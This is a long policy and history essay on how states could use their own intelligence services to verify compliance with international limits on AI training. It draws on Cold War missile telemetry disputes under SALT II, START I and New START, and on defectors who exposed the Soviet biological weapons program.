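# Signals, cyber and human intelligence as a way to verify foreign AI programs

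## Verifying a rival's AI program with one's own intelligence

Unilateral verification means using information gathered without another state's consent or help to judge whether that state is keeping a commitment. The practice developed with nuclear arms control. From the 1970s on, the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's missile forces with their own satellites and other sensors, and their treaties relied on this monitoring. Some researchers now want states to agree on limits for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but, as in nuclear arms control, rivals rarely accept a limit they cannot check. States could use inspectors or their own intelligence services, which have the practical advantage of not needing the other state's permission.

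Verifying a rival's AI program takes three steps. A state first collects information, such as a photograph, an intercepted call or a copied file. It then judges whether the facts amount to a violation, which also depends on how the commitment is worded. If it wants allies, an international body or its own public to act, it also has to convince them. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next, and different institutions can handle each step. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated in the 1990s but still not in force, an international network of sensors collects data, and a technical secretariat processes and distributes them. But each government judges compliance for itself. The secretariat has no power to state a conclusion about any country's compliance, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary that sets out the American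 reading of the treaty's verification article.

Convincing others is often the hardest step when the evidence is secret. The political scientist Jane Vaynman notes in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that accusations based on intelligence tend to have a flavor of "just trust us", because the accuser has to protect the people, access and techniques behind the finding.

### What there is to find

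An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. A developer produces them in a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips process an enormous amount of text and other data. The model makes predictions, and software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of data to improve the next predictions. Engineers measure the amount of calculation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as an addition. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training compute of that year's largest systems at roughly 10^25 FLOP. When the run ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

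Four kinds of collection could reach into such a program, besides satellite photography of its buildings.

- Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. It could catch managers, ministries and contractors discussing when a run will start and what it is for.
- Cyber intelligence comes from covert entry into computers and networks, and could reach training logs, test results and the weights themselves.
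- Procurement intelligence follows orders, shipments and payments, and could show how many chips a program has bought and where they went.
- A human source is a person inside a program who passes on information, whether as a recruit, as a defector or by his or her own choice. Such a person could explain what a model is meant to do, or reveal that an official declaration about it is false.

Which kind of intelligence matters most depends on how a state cheats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, separates declared from undeclared computing. For declared computing, the verifier needs to know that the state's models were developed as it claims and have the properties it claims. For undeclared computing, the verifier needs to know that known data centers have no computing time unaccounted for and that no hidden data centers exist.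 Satellites can help find hidden data centers, but they can do little to expose a false description of what the chips inside a known building are calculating.

Hidden sites are harder to find than the size of modern data centers suggests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of AI far beyond human ability. It rates how easily states could find clusters of various sizes, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip, and calculates that 16 such chips would need two years to reach the banned amount. The last column below extends the paper's calculation to larger clusters, generously assuming that they lose no efficiency.

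| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Difficulty of finding it, per Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably relatively easy | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 12 days |
| 100 | Below this size, possibly quite difficult | About 4 months |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years |

A cluster of a thousand chips, which intelligence services might or might not find, could therefore break the proposed limit in under two weeks. Raising the limit to 10^25 FLOP would help, because the same chips would need about four months to break it. The help would be temporary, since Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year, so the services would have to watch for smaller and smaller clusters. As the buildings become less conspicuous, the services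 would rely more on intercepted messages, purchase records, network access and human sources.

### What treaties protect

National technical means is the treaty term for a state's own monitoring systems, chiefly satellites and remote sensors. The phrase entered arms control with the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements of 1972, and later treaties on intermediate-range missiles, strategic weapons and conventional forces in Europe contain nearly identical clauses. These clauses usually prohibit each side from interfering with the other's monitoring systems or using deliberate concealment to defeat them.

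The American commentary on the test-ban treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists text, lists reconnaissance satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations among the systems that count as national technical means. A party may not destroy, blind or jam such systems when another state uses them lawfully, but it may shield sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. During the negotiations, some governments argued that states with better sensors would use them selectively against others, and they wanted to bar inspection requests based on evidence from them. The United States opposed this, and the final text lets a government base an inspection request on its own technical means.

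The protection applies only if states' use of these means is consistent with generally recognized principles of international law. The sceptical governments added a reference to respect for the sovereignty of states to the test-ban treaty. American officials maintained that this changed nothing, since sovereignty was already one of the recognized principles.

Satellites in orbit and ships on the high seas can easily collect intelligence without breaching international law, but this is harder for spies and hackers. A recruited official breaks his own country's secrecy laws on its soil at the request of a foreign power, and an intruder in a developer's network takes data from machines inside the target state without permission. A guest post on the legal site Just Security argues that a covert wiretapping program that operates on another state's territory and violates its privacy laws breaches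 that territory just as kidnapping someone off its streets would. The post also argues that running the equipment from an embassy does not make the program lawful, because diplomats may gather information only by lawful means. A Canadian court reasoned similarly when it refused the country's intelligence service a warrant for covert surveillance abroad, which it thought likely to breach the customary rules on sovereign equality and non-intervention.

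Other lawyers disagree. Lubin draws on a range of international legal sources to argue that states already recognize peacetime intelligence gathering as a limited sovereign prerogative, and that the international legal order could not function without it.

This dispute matters less for verification than it might seem. Even if Lubin is right that a state may lawfully spy, the target may still arrest the source, expel the diplomat and remove the intruder from its network. National technical means are special because the other side promises not to interfere with them, and the treaties discussed here contain no clear promise of that kind for recruited agents or network intruders. It is hard to see how a treaty could include one. A state that promised not to catch spies checking on its missiles would also have to let in spies seeking everything else, since it could not tell them apart.

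Only some signals intelligence fits the treaty idea. Recording a missile test's radio emissions from a ship offshore clearly fits, but tapping a cable inside the country does not, even if both deliver the same information.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspectors can see more than satellites can, but states often refuse them, and wanting to cheat is only one reason. "Why Arms Control is So Rare", an earlier article by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes the transparency-security trade-off: information that proves compliance can also help an enemy attack. An agreement is better than an arms race only if each side can see enough to detect a violation while hiding enough to preserve the balance of power. Sometimes no amount of access satisfies both requirements. For example, to show that it has not deployed a weapon at any of its bases, a state has to disclose where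 the bases are, which gives the other side a list of targets.

Vaynman extends the idea by asking how monitoring technology changes the severity of the trade-off. She looks at what a state can observe on its own, how each side can conceal things, and what she calls demonstrable control, meaning that the monitored state can be sure what information the monitor does and does not collect. A fixed camera offers much of this control because both sides can agree on its resolution and line of sight. A human inspector offers less because he can turn his head and will remember what he saw even if his notes are confiscated.

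Only her claim about unilateral monitoring bears on intelligence. A state's satellites photograph a rival's bases whether or not an agreement exists. If the state also uses those pictures to check a treaty, the rival loses nothing more. Agreements that depend only on unilateral monitoring therefore avoid the trade-off, but they can cover only what that monitoring can detect. When states could see nothing smaller than ships and missiles, they may have been willing to negotiate only about those.

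The intelligence methods used to verify arms control carry over quite well to AI when they observe data centers from outside. Their use inside the program is doubtful, because the evidence can be the very thing a rival would want to steal. Photographing a missile silo does not give a country the missile, but an intelligence service that copies a model's weights to test whether the model breaks a rule has acquired the model. The access it used could also let it damage the program. Nor can the service show that it limited what it took, since a target that notices the intrusion cannot tell whether the intruder wanted only the training logs or everything.

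One defense of Vaynman's argument is that rival services will try to get into leading AI developers with or without an agreement. If so, the agreement itself adds little exposure, and her argument holds in its strict form. This defense seems right but incomplete, because an agreement also makes it more valuable to know what the other side is doing, which gives both services a reason to try harder. Vaynman allows for a mild version of this in the case of early satellites. When satellites were scarce, a treaty that made their work easier may have freed them for other spying, which would have indirectly harmed the target.

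### What proposed AI agreements ask of intelligence services

An early list by Wasil and colleagues has ten verification methods, five of which they call national technical means: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They use the term for any method that works without the suspected state's approval, a much broader meaning than it has in treaties. Calling whistleblowers national technical means does not give them the treaty protection from interference that satellites have.

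Espionage barely appears in the list, except as a way a state might obtain data on a rival's electricity grid. A state could use the amount of power reaching a data center to estimate roughly how much computing it does, though Wasil and colleagues caution that such estimates may catch only large violations. They also pair each method with a way to evade it. A state could bury a data center or pump its heat into a large body of water, place it inside a power plant to mask its electricity use, buy through shell companies, make its own chips or use older ones, and keep the organization small and secretive so that few people know enough to talk.

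Baker and colleagues give intelligence a much more formal role. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance without the others. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use external devices that read network traffic or measure quantities such as power. The remaining three depend on people. They are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence activities, in which the paper includes human, cyber and signals intelligence. Satellite imagery is only a supplementary method, because a determined state could get around it. The scheme therefore gives a primary role to the methods with the weakest legal protection and a secondary one to satellite imagery, which arms control treaties protect most firmly.

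The case for the intelligence layer is that large groups find it hard to keep secrets, and training a leading model has typically taken hundreds of people. Evading one detection method can also expose a violator to another. A state that put a data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have built them, and a foreign intelligence service could have a source in that company. However, Baker and colleagues point out that a violator could confine the work to a small, vetted and closely watched team, and that such teams may shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

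They note that intelligence has precedents and may work without the other side's cooperation, but they call it "more adversarial" than the alternatives, harder for third parties to verify, and of unclear effectiveness. They would leave it to national services because states have spent decades building these capabilities, while international agencies have not, and because an international agency that spied would expose every member to a new risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national services. Countries with weak services could rely on countries with strong ones. For example, in an agreement that bound the United States and China, a third country might trust each of the two to watch the other out of self-interest. Self-interest would probably make them look hard for violations, but it is less certain that they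 would report honestly what they found.

The most detailed text is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, which they offer as a goal while conceding that there is no political will for it. Under the draft, the United States and China each run an independent verification effort built on their existing intelligence communities. A central technical body must pass everything it receives to both countries. Other parties can submit what their intelligence services discover, but the draft obliges nobody to spy. Scher and colleagues consider such a duty unnecessary because every state that feared a dangerous AI system would already be looking for one. They also note that giving the central body a sufficient intelligence capability of its own would be unprecedented.

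The treaty's inspection rules make this intelligence more important. A party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the Executive Council must approve the request by consensus. The host must then grant access within 24 hours. The council's initial members are the United States and China. Unless the rules barred a suspected state from voting on its own case, either could block an inspection on its territory, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence.

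Scher and colleagues do not expect that to be enough. They think a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could go unnoticed, and that work inside military facilities may be out of reach. The draft therefore adds protection for whistleblowers and their families, including asylum abroad, and voids any confidentiality agreement that would silence them. This goes well beyond the older treaties, since it asks a government to tolerate its own citizens reporting its violations to a rival. The value of the protection would depend on whether a government that was already cheating honored it.

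The draft also repeats the two traditional undertakings not to interfere with national technical means and not to engage in deliberate concealment. Scher and colleagues describe these means as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing. On that reading, the parties may use hackers and recruited agents, but the undertakings do not protect them. It is less clear what counts as concealment at a data center. Developers encrypt their traffic and secure their networks to prevent theft of model weights, and these precautions also keep out foreign intelligence services looking for signs of a prohibited training run. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s over the encryption of radio signals from missile tests.

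## Missile telemetry and the SALT II encryption dispute

Engineers rarely recover a long-range missile intact after a test, so they have it radio measurements to the ground during flight. This broadcast, called telemetry, typically includes acceleration, temperatures and stage separation times, according to *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet from the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation.

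Any receiver with a clear line of sight to a missile can record the telemetry it broadcasts. Throughout the Cold War, the United States did so from ground stations, ships, aircraft and satellites. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, took charge of this collection in 1959. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) recounts that NSA analysts wanted to know how much a Soviet missile could lift, how far it could fly, how accurate it was and what was going wrong in its development.

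### Working out a missile's properties

An eavesdropper receives telemetry as an unlabeled stream of bits. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an American commentary on a later treaty, describes the usual layout. The testing side groups bits into words and words into frames, and a fixed pattern of bits marks the start or end of each frame. A given position in the frame may hold readings from one instrument for the whole flight or from several instruments in rotation.

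An eavesdropper has to reconstruct this layout, which the engineers already know. According to Bernard, analysts had to confirm that a signal was telemetry, link it to a particular test and work out what the test was for. They then had to work out which channel carried which measurement and how the instrument's readings had been converted into numbers. Some channels are easier to recognize than others. A reading that climbs for two minutes and then drops to almost nothing is probably acceleration, because a rocket accelerates harder as it burns off fuel and stops accelerating when the engine cuts out.

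In *Telemetry Analysis*, an article from 1964, a CIA analyst ranked acceleration along the missile's length above every other measurement. It is so useful because force equals mass times acceleration. If the engine's thrust stays constant, any change in acceleration reveals a change in mass:

mass after ÷ mass before = acceleration before ÷ acceleration after

Suppose the last part of a missile, with its warheads still attached, has a mass of 2,200 kg, and a small engine accelerates it at 1.00 m/s². When it releases a warhead, the measured acceleration rises to 1.10 m/s². The engine's thrust hasn't changed, so the mass must have fallen to 1.00/1.10, or about 91%, of its earlier value, a loss of 200 kg. The fuel burned in the meantime hardly matters, because an engine this weak uses less than a kilogram per second.

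The acceleration readings give only the percentage. To convert it to kilograms, the analyst needs a mass or thrust from another source, such as a fuel load estimated from the missile's size. Even an uncertainty of 0.01 m/s² in each of the two readings means the warhead could weigh anything from about 160 to 240 kg.

The same channel gives clues to the fuel. If thrust and fuel flow are constant, 1/acceleration falls over time in a straight line whose steepness is one divided by the exhaust speed. An acceleration that rises from 20 to 30 m/s² in 50 seconds implies an exhaust speed of 3,000 m/s, which is typical for liquid fuel. Exhaust from solid fuel is usually somewhat slower. According to *Telemetry Analysis*, an analyst with a fair sample of the signal from powered flight could usually tell liquid from solid fuel, say whether there was more than one stage, and estimate the ratio of payload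 to total weight.

Bernard notes that no single kind of sensor could answer all the analysts' questions, so they combined telemetry with radar, infrared and optical data. Even the combined data could mislead them. American analysts had studied telemetry and radar data on the Soviet SS-6 rocket for years before the Soviet Union displayed it at the Paris Air Show in 1967. Wonus writes in *The Case of SS6* that the display exposed many weaknesses in how they had evaluated their evidence.

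### What SALT II required each side to know

The second Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, SALT II, made this kind of analysis part of treaty verification. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It limited the number of missiles and many of their properties, including throw-weight, which is the combined weight of the warheads in their protective shells, the device that releases them and any decoys. Analysts could count missile silos in satellite images, but they could not measure throw-weight that way.

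| SALT II limit on land-based missiles | What the other side needed to measure |
|---|---|
| A modified missile counted as a new type if its throw-weight or launch weight changed by more than 5% | Masses, which analysts could calculate from acceleration |
| It also counted as new if the number of stages or the type of fuel in any stage changed | Acceleration throughout powered flight |
| No existing type could carry more warheads than it had carried in tests by May 1979 | Each release of a warhead, and each maneuver that imitated a release |
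| Multiple warheads on an existing type could not be lighter than the lightest already tested on it | The mass lost at each release |

Each side could test and deploy only one new type of missile, so the 5% rule mattered a great deal. For a missile with a throw-weight of 2,200 kg, the margin was 110 kg.

### The rule on encryption

The 1972 SALT I agreement banned deliberate concealment, but the ban did not mention telemetry. During the 1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt some of the telemetry from its missile tests. American stations could still record the signal but could not turn the encrypted channels into measurements.

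Neither government wanted a complete ban on encryption. Soviet negotiators argued that the United States did not need test data to verify limits on new missiles, and the Americans were unwilling to reveal all of their own flight data, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

Early in 1979, shortly before the treaty was ready, the United States lost its listening posts in northern Iran because of the Iranian revolution. Their location was hard to replace because many Soviet test ranges lay deep inside the country. The main American telemetry station in the Pacific, on the Alaskan island of Shemya, faced the Kamchatka peninsula, where the test missiles came down. It could observe the end of a flight, but the engines burned near the start, thousands of kilometers to the west and below Shemya's horizon. The posts in Iran had been close enough to the launch site at Tyuratam to pick up telemetry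 from part of that phase, which told analysts the most about the missile's stages and lifting power. Opponents of SALT II in the US Senate used the loss to argue that the United States could not verify the treaty.

Article XV of SALT II repeated the ban on deliberate concealment, and an agreed interpretation, called a common understanding, applied the ban to telemetry. Each side could transmit its test data however it liked, including in encrypted form, but neither could deliberately deny telemetry to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

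The rule therefore allowed encryption of data unrelated to the treaty, such as a warhead's internal temperature, and prohibited encryption of data that the other side needed to verify compliance. The two sides did not agree on a list of either kind of data.

### Why Washington could not name the channels

The United States could have settled the matter by listing the channels it needed, but the list would have exposed what American intelligence could and could not do. For example, a Soviet missile might broadcast 50 channels and encrypt 20 of them. If Washington complained that it needed channel 12, Soviet engineers would learn that American analysts had identified it as the acceleration reading, probably from earlier tests without encryption, and could decode it. They would also learn that American radars could not supply the same information accurately enough. They could infer that each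 encrypted channel missing from the complaint either had no bearing on the treaty or carried information the United States could get another way.

The Soviet Union could have used such a list to rearrange its channels and hide the measurements that the Americans found hardest to replace, but without one it could maintain that its encryption did not impede anything. The wording of the rule caused much of this trouble, because whether encryption impedes verification depends on what else the verifying side can see, which an intelligence service tries to keep secret. The American government has remained careful about this information. The Space Review reports that when the government released a history of telemetry collection that Bernard wrote in 2004, substantial parts were still blacked out.

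The treaty gave such disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, a body of American and Soviet representatives set up in 1972. There the two sides could discuss compliance, exchange information voluntarily, consider cases in which one had unintentionally obstructed the other's monitoring, and agree on procedures or propose amendments. But the commission had no independent members and no power to rule on a complaint or order either side to stop encrypting.

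American diplomats in Geneva warned their Soviet counterparts that encryption was a serious obstacle to a new agreement. A confidential forum can keep a government's evidence from the press and third countries, but it could not help much here because Washington most wanted to hide its abilities from the Soviets themselves. The commission's best option was probably to agree on a list of physical quantities, such as acceleration and the times of warhead releases, that each side would leave unencrypted. This would have revealed much less about American abilities than a list of channels, since anyone could work out from the treaty's limits that these quantities mattered.

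### The American charges

In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet violations of arms control agreements. In his message, he said the Soviet Union was violating two SALT II provisions, one on telemetry encryption and the other on the modernization of land-based missiles (Reagan Library, 1984). The administration repeated both findings in a February 1985 report (Reagan Library, 1985). *Violating SALT*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claimed that the encryption also violated the 1972 agreements.

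The charge was plausible. Press accounts of an internal American report said that the data missing from tests of three new Soviet missiles were not normally available from any other source. If so, the encryption did impede verification. The same report assumed that the Soviets knew this, which weakens the case for American secrecy a little, at least for those three missiles. Washington would still have had to conceal what it knew about how the channels were arranged and how well it could read the rest of the telemetry.

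Outsiders had little means of checking the finding. A compromise permitted some encryption, and the Los Angeles Times judged only that the Soviets "may have deliberately concealed test data". The related dispute over the SS-25 missile was also unclear. Washington considered the SS-25 a second new type, when the treaty allowed only one, while Moscow called it a modernized version of the older SS-13. American intelligence admitted that its data on the SS-13 were patchy, which made it hard to say how far the two missiles' throw-weights differed. Even full access to the SS-25's telemetry would not have filled those gaps. The weight of the warhead also appeared not to match the throw-weight, a discrepancy the Soviets attributed to test instruments on board.

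The public report omitted at least one accusation. Gertz (1986), citing unnamed sources, reported that a secret version listed a violation involving the throw-weight of a submarine-launched missile. The administration left the violation out of the version for Congress because sensitive equipment had detected it, and even the secret version did not describe the evidence.

The US Senate never ratified SALT II, and its term ended in December 1985. The administration said at the time that it would keep observing the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*. Reagan abandoned them in 1986, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists encryption among the violations he cited. The two governments had argued about the encryption rule for seven years without settling what it prohibited.

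### START I and the exchange of recordings

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) instead banned telemetry encryption, with narrow exceptions. It also banned jamming the signal or sending it in narrow radio beams that kept it from the other side's receivers. The treaty restricted encapsulation, which means storing measurements in a capsule on the missile instead of broadcasting them.

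Each side then had to give the other its own recordings. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the testing side had 50 days after a test flight to hand over tapes of everything the missile had broadcast. If the tapes were incomplete or unreadable, the recipient had 45 days to object, and the testing side had 30 days to explain or send better copies. Each side also had to let the other acquire the equipment to play the tapes. The tapes were better than most intercepts because the testing side could record the early part of the flight with receivers on its own territory.

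The treaty avoided the old argument about channels by specifying which measurements the testing side had to explain in full, so neither side had to reveal what signals it could receive or decode. For measurements needed to determine acceleration, stage separation and warhead release, the testing side had to supply the name, the place in the frame and the formula for converting the numbers into physical values. For other measurements, it had to explain the format but could use a code in place of a name. It also had to calculate and provide the missile's acceleration profile, using engineering estimates if it had taken no suitable measurements.

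The exceptions protected data about warheads. A side could encrypt telemetry from tests of retired missile types and from up to two tests a year of one existing type. In both cases, it could encrypt only data from the front section, which holds the warheads, and only after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. It could never encrypt data on the stages or on the device that releases the warheads. Encapsulation was allowed mainly for the part of re-entry when hot, electrically charged gas surrounds the warhead and blocks radio signals anyway.

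Interception was still useful because a government could check the tapes against the signals its own stations had picked up. The treaty supported this check even for encapsulated data. Where possible, the warhead had to broadcast its measurements before and after the radio blackout, along with some that it had recorded during the blackout. These broadcasts helped the other side judge whether the tapes were authentic.

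Under the State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, an annex to the treaty, neither government could publish the telemetry it received from the other without the other's agreement. This mattered little while each government only wanted to satisfy itself that the other was complying. But a government that wanted to prove a violation publicly would have needed the accused government's permission to show the tapes.

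### New START and its expiry

New START, signed in 2010, needed telemetry much less. It limited the number of deployed missiles, launchers and warheads but did not limit throw-weight or restrict new types. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation stated that telemetry was not required to verify any of the treaty's limits. The two sides still agreed to exchange telemetry for the sake of openness, covering an equal number of launches by each side, up to five a year. The launching country chose which launches to share and could encrypt the telemetry from the rest.

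In practice, the United States and Russia exchanged very little telemetry under New START. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs*, issued annually from 2012 to 2019, set the exchange at data from one launch per side each year. Under a 2012 agreement, published with the Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), the data normally ended with the command that separates the warhead-releasing device from the last stage, so they left out the later changes in acceleration that an analyst could use to work out the weight of individual warheads.

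The data could also be old. In 2018 the commission made its decision on April 19, and the two sides then had 60 days to hand over the recordings. Data on a launch from January 2017 could therefore arrive 17 months after the flight.

The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, objected that Russia would probably share data on its aging missiles and encrypt the tests of its new ones. The rules did not prevent this. But the treaty did not limit the properties that the missing telemetry would have revealed, so the complaint was mostly about losing general intelligence on Russian weapons.

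Russia stopped sending telemetry in 2023, when it suspended its participation in New START, and the United States stopped in response. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to observe its main limits for another year, without verification, but President Donald Trump did not accept the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). In *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), the Arms Control Association reported that no negotiations on new limits were under way that month. The expiry also ended the treaty's consultative commission, which the nuclear security nonprofit NTI regards as the loss of an established channel for dialogue.

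With New START gone, neither the United States nor Russia has a treaty duty to share telemetry with the other or leave it unencrypted. Each can still try to intercept the other's telemetry, and their other sensors remain useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the United States relied on national technical means when it judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. That judgment was tentative, and American inspectors were no longer visiting Russian bases to check it.

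### Why AI training is harder to overhear

A training run also produces a kind of telemetry. Engineers track how quickly the model's errors are falling, how heavily the chips are being used and which machines have failed. Because the chips stay in one place, ordinary cables can carry these measurements, so a ship or ground station outside the country has no equivalent of a missile's radio signal to record. To read the measurements, a foreign service would normally have to get into the network or find someone with access.

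A rule like the one in SALT II would also be harder to apply to AI. Soviet encryption attracted attention partly because American analysts had been able to read telemetry from earlier tests. AI developers encrypt data routinely, so encryption by itself is not evidence of cheating. A ban on encrypting measurements relevant to an agreement would raise the same question as in SALT II about which measurements are relevant. It could also expose the model weights if the same protections cover them.

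The START I approach looks more promising. States could agree on a few quantities, such as the number of chips, the length of a run and the total computation, and give each other the records. But START I had checks that would be missing here. A long-range missile launch is hard to hide, so each side generally knew when to expect a telemetry tape and could compare it with its own intercepts. A training run involves no event that is as hard to hide as a launch, and a developer could leave a run out of its records or alter the log. Measurements of a data center's electricity use might expose a crude falsification, but a careful one might come to light only if someone who had worked on the run was willing to talk.

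## Defectors and the hidden Soviet biological weapons program

No one inside the Soviet biological weapons program disclosed it until 17 years after Moscow signed the treaty that outlawed it. The treaty, the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, so each government had to judge the others' compliance from what it could find out itself.

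### A weapons program inside a civilian industry

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons program in 1969. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger one around genetic engineering, which promised germs better suited to war than natural strains. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the new program to a top-secret 1971 order that set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories with civilian staff. A second order, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so officials could present Biopreparat as part of a real civilian effort.

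The program was even more secret than the nuclear one because biological weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, were illegal. Staff needed a special clearance, and even Biopreparat's managers knew little about decisions at the top. The Soviet security service, the KGB, also gave staff a justification for their work. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed had been required to attend briefings at which the KGB claimed that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same.

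Some Soviet officials may have believed this. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American germ warfare buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because an empty laboratory proves little about what its former staff are doing elsewhere.

### What the West suspected

Biological laboratories are hard to judge from outside because most of their equipment has peaceful uses. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and sealed rooms protect the staff in either case. A satellite photograph can show a laboratory's size and whether it has a guarded fence, but not which strain is growing inside or why.

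The best early evidence of the program came from an accident. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the neighborhood where people fell ill. The CIA blamed weapons research, while Soviet officials insisted that the outbreak had natural causes such as tainted meat. People do catch anthrax from infected meat, and foreign investigators could not examine the site, so the two governments argued about the outbreak throughout the 1980s.

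Christopher Davis worked on the subject for British defense intelligence. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he recalled that academics cast doubt on the suspicions. By the middle to late 1980s, he and his colleagues were nonetheless sure that the Soviet Union had a substantial secret program. They knew "quite a lot of the bones", he said, but lacked detail, especially about the weapons.

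### What Pasechnik added

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist visiting France, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. He directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, and a University of Maryland (2013) presentation lists him as the first major defector from the program.

Davis helped question Pasechnik over several months. Western analysts had debated whether any Soviet germ weapons were for the battlefield or for strategic use, meaning attacks on whole populations that could decide a war. The first report of Pasechnik's claims persuaded Davis that much of the program was strategic, with plague and smallpox as the likely preferred weapons. Scientists were also trying to make plague resistant to antibiotics. Davis estimated that the civilian side alone had some 50 establishments and tens of thousands of people, all paid for from the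 military budget.

Pasechnik could explain the purpose of the work, which no photograph could have shown. But he was a single source making enormous claims, and *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) recounts that British officials were cautious about them at first.

### Confronting Moscow in private

Britain quietly shared the information with the United States. President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta that December and did not mention it. British ministers did not disclose it either. Hansard's *chemical and biological weapons*, from the official record of Parliament, quotes a defense minister as saying on March 30, 1990 only that the Soviet Union "has stated it is in compliance with its obligations". On April 27 a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that any evidence of a breach would be a serious matter, according to Hansard (1990). By then Britain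 had been collecting such evidence for six months, and according to Davis, Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher had authorized a formal protest or were about to.

The two countries' ambassadors delivered the protest in Moscow on May 14. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reconstructs the Soviet side from internal papers. The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a very selective account of the program. That week, in a limousine with only two interpreters present, US Secretary of State James Baker handed his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the subject. Bush raised it with Gorbachev at Camp David on June 2. Thatcher's staff then put it on the agenda for her meeting with Gorbachev, according to a list of files from the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (2016).

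This discretion probably had more to do with diplomacy than with protecting Pasechnik. Moscow knew he had left, and its officials were already preparing for questions. A defector's access ends on the day he leaves, so a government loses much less by using his information than by exposing a spy who is still in place. Hoffman notes that Bush had other pressing business with Gorbachev, including the future of Germany and Gorbachev's weakening hold on power. A public accusation could have endangered all of that, while a private one let Gorbachev close the program without humiliation.

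He either did not or could not take the opportunity. In January the Soviet Foreign Ministry had proposed telling the Americans a little about Sverdlovsk, but it backed down when the defense minister objected that this would contradict every earlier denial. On August 1, Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." After long negotiations, the private approach still led to the first British and American visits to Biopreparat sites in January 1991.

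By then the Soviet authorities had had more than a year to prepare. Davis and the other visitors saw four sites in two weeks. Their hosts filled the time with speeches, insisted on taking any photographs themselves and had removed anything incriminating. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, Davis found a dark steel chamber with a heavily dented inner door. When he asked for light, his hosts said that the bulb was missing or the switch was broken, and when a colleague passed him a flashlight, one of the hosts grabbed his hand and held on to it. They said builders had made the dents by hammering a badly fitting door into place. Davis thought the dents suggested that scientists had set off explosives in the chamber to test how germs spread.

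The visitors left more suspicious, though each oddity had some innocent explanation. Dents in a door would have meant even less to them if Pasechnik had not already described what the institutes were doing. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention by running an offensive program.

### Alibek and the limits of what defectors know

Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in the fall of 1992. He had earlier run one of Biopreparat's largest factories, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which was ready to make tons of anthrax if Moscow ordered it. Wright reports that Alibek confirmed what Pasechnik had said. The public still knew little about either man. In January 1993, an article in The Spectator (1993) claimed to be the first in the British press to name Pasechnik.

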